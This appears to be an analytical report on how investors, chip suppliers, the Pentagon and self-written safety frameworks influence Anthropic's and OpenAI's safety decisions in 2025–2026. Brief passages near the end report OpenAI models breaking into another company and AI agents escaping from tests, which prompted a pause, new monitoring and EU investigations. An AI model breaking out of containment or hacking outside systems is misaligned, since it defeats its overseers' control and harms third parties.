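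Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the $42 billion credit to cover them, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic also disclosed that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest". After a default, Broadcom could have more power over Anthropic than any ordinary shareholder, even without a board seat.

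Banks and investment firms also have a financial stake in Anthropic's lease payments. In October, Blackstone and three banks announced financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Lenders like these mainly want the payments made on time, and they have no obvious reason to excuse a late one caused by Anthropic's caution.

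### Could Anthropic afford a six-month delay?

A long delay is a realistic possibility. In a November amendment to its registration statement, Anthropic said it "may imminently" reach the threshold in its safety framework for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. This could trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

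If Anthropic held back its main new model for six months from October 1, 2026, it would still have to pay the $70.7 billion of commitments due over the next year. Its operating expenses other than computing were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. At that rate, they would add $22.6 billion over the year, for a total of $93.3 billion.

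The example assumes that the commitments cover all the computing Anthropic buys and that none of the payments can be postponed. It ignores taxes, interest and the cash Anthropic held before its public offering. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 46.7% from the second. How customers respond to the delay matters most.

| What happens to revenue | Revenue over the year | Left after $93.3 billion of payments |
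| --- | --- | --- |
| No delay, and revenue keeps growing 46.7% a quarter | $193.6 billion | $100.3 billion |
| Revenue is flat for two quarters, then grows 46.7% a quarter | $95.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Revenue is flat all year | $67.8 billion | −$25.5 billion |
| Revenue falls by a quarter and stays there | $50.9 billion | −$42.5 billion |

Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private share sale alongside it, according to Zinner. That would cover the shortfall in either of the last two rows, and even the whole year's payments if Anthropic had no revenue. So the contracts don't make a six-month delay unaffordable.

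The delay would still be extremely expensive. In the second row, it costs Anthropic about half of the revenue it would otherwise have earned. The first row is probably too optimistic, because few companies keep growing that fast and more customers would require more computing. Cape Fear Advisors also calculated a slower path without any delay, with revenue of $81.7 billion over the four quarters.

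The danger is larger after the first year, when the commitments due by the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. If revenue never rose above its third-quarter level and other expenses stayed the same, the money from the offering would run out around the start of 2029. Anthropic could cancel some contracts or raise more money before then. But a manager who feared that a delay would lose customers for good would have a strong reason to release the model.

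Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it still does, it has some margin for bad luck. But a safety delay would use up that margin, which Anthropic might need at the same time for an ordinary fall in demand.

### What the suppliers stand to lose

Anthropic's best reply is that it has several competing suppliers and a great deal of cash, so it can more easily refuse any one of them. Google's remaining conditional funding is less than a tenth of what Anthropic kept from the offering. In terms of the earlier refusal-cost model, Google's share of the money is small and Anthropic could probably replace most of it. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) also considers financing unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing for advanced AI.

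The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Anthropic is due to become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027, and Broadcom has promised to support part of the value of the leased chips. Broadcom could therefore lose a lot of money if Anthropic failed, which gives it a reason not to force a default over one delayed model.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI are a harder case, because Elon Musk's company also develops competing models. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under them, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A cancellation in early 2027 could leave Anthropic short of computing capacity, because much of the capacity meant to replace these computers will arrive later. It would also hurt Musk's company. According to Cape Fear Advisors, an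 unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

No public evidence shows that Google, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom or SpaceXAI has used its contract to influence a safety decision at Anthropic. Zinner also distinguishes between having rights and using them. The absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would probably not hear about a private warning, and managers who anticipate a supplier's reaction don't need a warning to be influenced by it.

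Google, Amazon and Broadcom compete for Anthropic's business, but each earns more if Anthropic sells more. None has an obvious financial interest in a long pause, and switching from one to another would not change that.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is better evidence of how contractual rights can become bargaining power. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI couldn't simply buy computing elsewhere if Microsoft had too little or charged too much. Microsoft also got a license to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue, which press reports later put at 20%.

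Microsoft's license did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. If OpenAI developed a system too dangerous to hand to a commercial partner, the board could in principle withhold it from Microsoft by declaring it AGI.

It was unclear how much power the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI in practice. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. A system can be dangerous long before it earns that much. OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause, but Microsoft reportedly wanted the clause removed during the 2025 negotiations, so it seems to have had some influence.

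Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board, which could no longer make the decision alone. Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted until 2032 and covered models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business.

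In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership again. Microsoft's license stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue payments would continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress. Declaring AGI would no longer end those payments, so the companies had one less reason to argue over what the term meant.

The panel improves on the old arrangement, because OpenAI had a financial interest in declaring AGI early and Microsoft had one in denying it. But the nonprofit lost a way to keep its most capable systems from its largest investor. The safety guardrails may replace some of that protection, depending on terms the companies have not published. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, which probably helped Microsoft win longer rights. This is much better evidence of influence than the existence of a contract clause, though the negotiations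 were more about money and technology than any particular safety decision.

OpenAI now has computing contracts with several suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and the $250 billion with Microsoft. This total takes contracts at face value and includes sums that are only upper limits. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't estimate the cost of a delay at OpenAI as they can for Anthropic.

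### FTX and the Gulf funds

These contracts would create pressure whoever the funder was. Two episodes at Anthropic help to show when the investor's identity matters as well.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. Its stake of about 8% carried no voting rights. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, but Anthropic had already received the money. The shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. No public evidence suggests that either FTX or the estate changed Anthropic's research.

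Anthropic still cared who bought the shares. CNBC reported in March 2024 that it had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. The largest buyer in the first sale was a company tied to Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The shares had no votes and the sale brought Anthropic no new money, so the buyer gained little obvious leverage. Anthropic's reasons for excluding one Gulf monarchy and not the other probably had more to do with reputation and security than with control.

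In July 2025 Anthropic went further and considered asking Gulf governments for new money. WIRED published parts of a message to staff in which Amodei acknowledged that investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would probably enrich dictators. He was unhappy about this, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that staying at the front of AI development would be much harder without the region's capital, and that Anthropic could accept purely financial investments while still opposing large AI data centers in the Gulf.

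Amodei himself raised the strongest objection to this plan in his message, where he recognized that the hope of money in future rounds would give the investors some soft power. He proposed to take what Anthropic could get without conditions and hold firm if the investors asked for more. This is sensible, but it relies on the managers' resolve and would not bind later managers. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's backers included sovereign wealth funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. It is not publicly known whether either fund has asked for anything beyond a return.

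An investor's identity seems to matter most when the company expects to need that investor again. FTX could offer nothing more after it collapsed. A sovereign fund can keep investing for decades, and may want data centers, chips or political support in return. Anthropic's public offering has weakened such leverage for now, because the company has raised more than it needs for a year and can sell shares to almost anyone.

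## Limits on military use when the defense department is the customer

A use restriction is a contract term or policy that forbids a customer from using a technology for stated purposes. A defense department that objects to a restriction can buy elsewhere, like any customer, but it also belongs to a government that can punish the supplier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all told the U.S. military that some uses of their AI were off limits. Google dropped its limits in 2025, and OpenAI loosened its own. Anthropic kept two restrictions in 2026, lost the Pentagon as a customer, and is still in court over the government's penalties.

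### Google's pledge on weapons

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018, after the work became public, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees reportedly resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

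Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Under them, Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

The pledge had no legal protection. It was a page on Google's website, and no outside body had to approve a change. Google's staff protected it, and they had leverage because AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The pledge was also cheap to keep. Managers told staff that the Maven contract was worth $9 million, and even the $250 million a year forecast in leaked emails would have been about 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google also cited the principles when it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in October 2018. But it lacked some of the required security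 certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the pledge.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

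By then the employees had less bargaining power. Alphabet had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 Google fired dozens of people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Military business had also become more attractive. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies that could compete for up to $9 billion in cloud orders. Google's competitors were taking military work too, so they would probably have taken any business Google refused. Google has not said how much any of this influenced its decision.

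### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic wanted military customers from early on. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the later dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

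Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human making the decision. But Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

In the fall of 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made new kinds of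 surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On February 26, Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand.

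The publicity seems to have angered officials as much as the refusal. They thought Amodei was appealing to his own employees and to engineers at other AI companies, who might turn against military work, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). This was a reasonable worry after Maven.

### The designation and the courts

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

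Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

| | First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
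| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld, 2–1, on September 25 |
| Latest position | Not in force | In force, with a request for rehearing pending in late November |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The first law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a deployed model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also threw out Trump's ban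 and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more deference. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. In April, the court had compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

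The rulings concern different laws, so they could both be right, but the judges disagreed about how far to trust Hegseth's account of the risk. Katsas's worry about unpredictable models is sensible, and a Justice Department lawyer similarly called them "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Fortune (2026). But the worry applies equally to the models that would replace Claude, so it does little to justify singling out Anthropic. That case depends on whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust the company, and the published evidence for that is thin.

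On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to reconsider the decision, arguing that it gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear this case too.

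A win would not necessarily bring the Pentagon back as a customer. By June it was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It had stopped using Claude by early October, about two months later than planned, because Claude was built into so many systems. One of them was the Maven Smart System, run by the software company Palantir, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which draws on BBC coverage. Maven had already continued without Google and can do the same without Anthropic, because a supplier's restriction covers only that supplier's models.

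### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of roughly $14 billion that February. Under the earlier refusal-cost model, the funder's share was so small that Anthropic could easily give it up.

The designation threatened far more, because it pressured other companies that buy from Anthropic and also supply the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated the loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue.

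That forecast assumed every measure would take effect, and Lin blocked the broadest ones within a month. Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's announcement, telling Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic later said the designation had cost it billions in lost business. The company has a legal interest in claiming a large figure, and no published accounts separate the loss from its other sales.

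The company kept growing despite the loss. Its annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for its public offering, according to Particle News. Even if the dispute cost Anthropic $5 billion over the year, that would be less than a third of its revenue in the third quarter alone. Anthropic still warned investors that government hostility could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

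### What OpenAI agreed to

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones. In June 2025 it won its own Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

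Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, Sam Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism of the terms, it negotiated stronger wording on surveillance within days. It has published only extracts of the contract.

| Subject | What Anthropic insisted on | What OpenAI accepted |
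| --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Military uses outside the two restrictions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, consistent with applicable law |
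| Checking compliance | Anthropic could not see or block uses | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved |

The contracts differ most on weapons. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon can also rewrite that policy. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if they later change, but outsiders can't confirm this from the published extracts of the contract.

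OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic was to detect a violation, because it can build some limits into the system it operates. Anthropic had a firmer promise from the Pentagon but no way to check whether the Pentagon kept it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

On surveillance, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something fairly close to what it had refused Anthropic. Officials may have found a limit easier to accept when the contract tied it to existing law. Or they may mainly have wanted to punish Anthropic for arguing in public, which was Lin's conclusion.

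### Elected officials and private suppliers

The government's best argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Voters can't remove the chief executive of an AI company as they can a president. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders might have to consult several companies' policies before using their own equipment. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions to one of its restrictions. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that intolerable. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful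 military uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's engineers know how Claude fails, and an error in an autonomous weapon could kill people. "Lawful" is also a weak standard where Congress has not updated the law to address AI. For example, the government can legally buy large amounts of personal data, and AI can combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people.

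These positions are compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy from someone else, because officials can decide what the military does while Anthropic decides what it sells. They conflict if only one company can supply what the military needs. That was not obviously true here, since Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The argument about democratic control justified ending Anthropic's contract, but it is a much weaker justification for telling contractors to stop all other business with the company.

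### Why Anthropic could refuse

The most direct cause was a decision by Anthropic's leaders. Amodei handled the negotiations and announced the refusal before any court had ruled. OpenAI's leaders said they had similar concerns but signed. Google's leaders deleted the company's public pledge.

Anthropic's governance allowed it to refuse the Pentagon's terms but is not known to have caused the refusal. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, it could put its mission ahead of a contract without much fear of a shareholder lawsuit, and its investors couldn't easily replace the board. Directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not yet hold a majority in February, and there is no public evidence that the trust took part in the decision. A different chief executive could probably have accepted the terms under the same structure.

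Anthropic's other revenue mattered a great deal. The company lost the Pentagon contract and some nervous customers, but it was growing fast enough to still raise $65 billion from investors that spring. A company that got 60% of its income from the Pentagon might have collapsed within months, even with firm leaders.

The courts made the refusal easier to sustain by blocking the order that would have cut Anthropic off from military contractors altogether, but they did not protect Anthropic's place as a supplier. If Lin had ruled the other way in March, Anthropic would have faced a much harder choice, because it depends on computers from Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon.

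Anthropic therefore kept the two restrictions through a damaging conflict, a test that Google's pledge never faced. But it had conceded most of its other restrictions to the Pentagon before the dispute became public. Its leaders could still give up the remaining two if the Pentagon offered to lift the designation in return.

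## Safety policies that a company can rewrite

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic kept its two military restrictions that week, but the new version dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a framework, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that another 11 companies have adopted something similar. The companies write these policies themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs.

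### How a framework works

A framework lists dangerous things a model might be able to do. For each one, the company sets a capability threshold, the level at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough. Staff test new models against the thresholds, and if a model has crossed one, the company has to add safeguards before going further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they usually include conditions for halting development.

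Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger protection against misuse and theft for any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If testers couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold like this, Anthropic had to act as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic turned on the stronger safeguards in May 2025.

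The tests have been less decisive than Anthropic expected. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either. More powerful models become available before longer laboratory studies finish. The assessment of risk therefore depends heavily on who interprets the results.

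At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company's leaders reject recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can still delay a release.

To amend Anthropic's policy, the same two people must propose the change and the board must approve it. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its consent. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the trustees' approval for some other decisions. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to order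 an outside review. The board could remove these powers by amending the policy, but the trustees elect most of the board and could replace directors who tried.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had made the risk acceptable. The policy always had an exception, which in 2023 covered an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

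The exception was in a footnote, and many people seem to have thought the commitment was unconditional. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression.

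Most of the earlier revisions were smaller. In October 2024 Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six, because the short interval had led to rushed tests. It also disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, among other lapses (Anthropic's log of changes). In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger security standard, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't much affect the risk. That may be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can loosen a requirement just as it takes effect.

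Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed much more. The table compares the version before it with the latest one.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are inadequate | No training or deployment, apart from the exception | A duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Model theft by foreign governments | Protection required at the highest threshold for AI research | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
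| A model that can replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risk from misaligned goals | No such threshold |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Public reports | On particular capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months |

Anthropic's main reason was that one developer can't make AI safe by stopping alone, because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible without government help.

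The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, but said that this ability was becoming hard to rule out. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for that ability. Anthropic did publish a report it had separately promised on the model's sabotage risks.

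The two remaining duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither duty would apply if even one competitor close behind Anthropic were careless.

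In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition of this threshold. Under the new definition, the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach the threshold. It also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is right, which leaves the choice to its managers.

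Williams and Freund accept the argument against pausing alone. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, they argue, it would have been tempted to understate how much risk its own models added. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. A report admitting high risk, published while the company carries on, is unlikely to have the same effect.

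The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic gave up the commitment before anyone knew what the company would lose by keeping it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless competitors went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

### OpenAI's rewrite and its August pause

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the rewrite as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The new version reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that the lower levels had helped people compare models, though they had few practical consequences. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe and do, saying the risk did not fit its definition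 of severe harm.

The rewrite added an exception for competition. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company as writing "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is more open than a footnote, but each company can now loosen its safeguards, or escape a duty to delay, by pointing to the other's conduct.

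OpenAI kept its rule to stop developing a model that reached a Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company did not say which safeguards would let it start again.

That gap became important on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had Critical hacking abilities. Coming soon after the Hugging Face incident, this led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

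OpenAI's slowdown is some of the best evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. OpenAI slowed down at its own expense, without a court order, in the year it filed for a stock market listing. The framework was not the only pressure on OpenAI, whose models had just broken into another company. The pause was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level and had not done so. OpenAI was therefore deciding which safeguards were enough as it went along. It had told reporters in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

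### Did funders cause these changes?

| Change | The company's stated reason | Type of reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic tests less often, 2024 | Short deadlines led to poor tests | New knowledge |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 2025 | Insiders add little to the risk | New knowledge |
| OpenAI may loosen safeguards if a competitor does, 2025 | The level of risk may change | Competition |
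| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, 2026 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Competition, ambiguous tests and weak regulation |
| OpenAI publishes a second framework, 2026 | New laws require one | Regulation |
| OpenAI tightens security and monitoring, 2026 | A more dangerous model and a serious incident | New knowledge |

No direct evidence links any of these changes to a funder's demand. Neither Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 nor the review by Williams and Freund mentions one, but such a demand could have stayed private, as Microsoft's messages about OpenAI's board did until Musk sued.

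The evidence that competition drove the change is much better. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that dropping the pause reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The Wall Street Journal also attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considered that explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

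Competition and funding are hard to separate, though. A company that falls behind loses customers and then finds it harder to raise money. A month after version 3.0, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion that depended partly on Anthropic's revenue, and a firm commitment to pause would have made that money less certain. But this timing doesn't show that Google wanted the change, or that Anthropic made it with Google in mind. A company with no investors could make Anthropic's argument if it believed that staying at the front helped it make AI safer.

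### What makes a framework harder to abandon

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

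Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework if it explains the change. The $1 million fine is also tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The whistleblower rules may matter more, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its policy. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a breach.

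The European Union's AI Act goes further and imposes duties that a company can't rewrite. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate.

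The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their AI agents escaped from tests, Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would do little to replace Anthropic's old promise about training, since much of the danger can arise before release.

Outside audits are the newest check. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first audits may start before anyone has decided what they should cover.

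An auditor can tell the public whether a company followed its policy, but full compliance with a weak policy gives little assurance of safety. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Outsiders could learn more from these evaluations than from a procedural check, as long as the groups don't come to depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access.

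### Penalties and weaker promises

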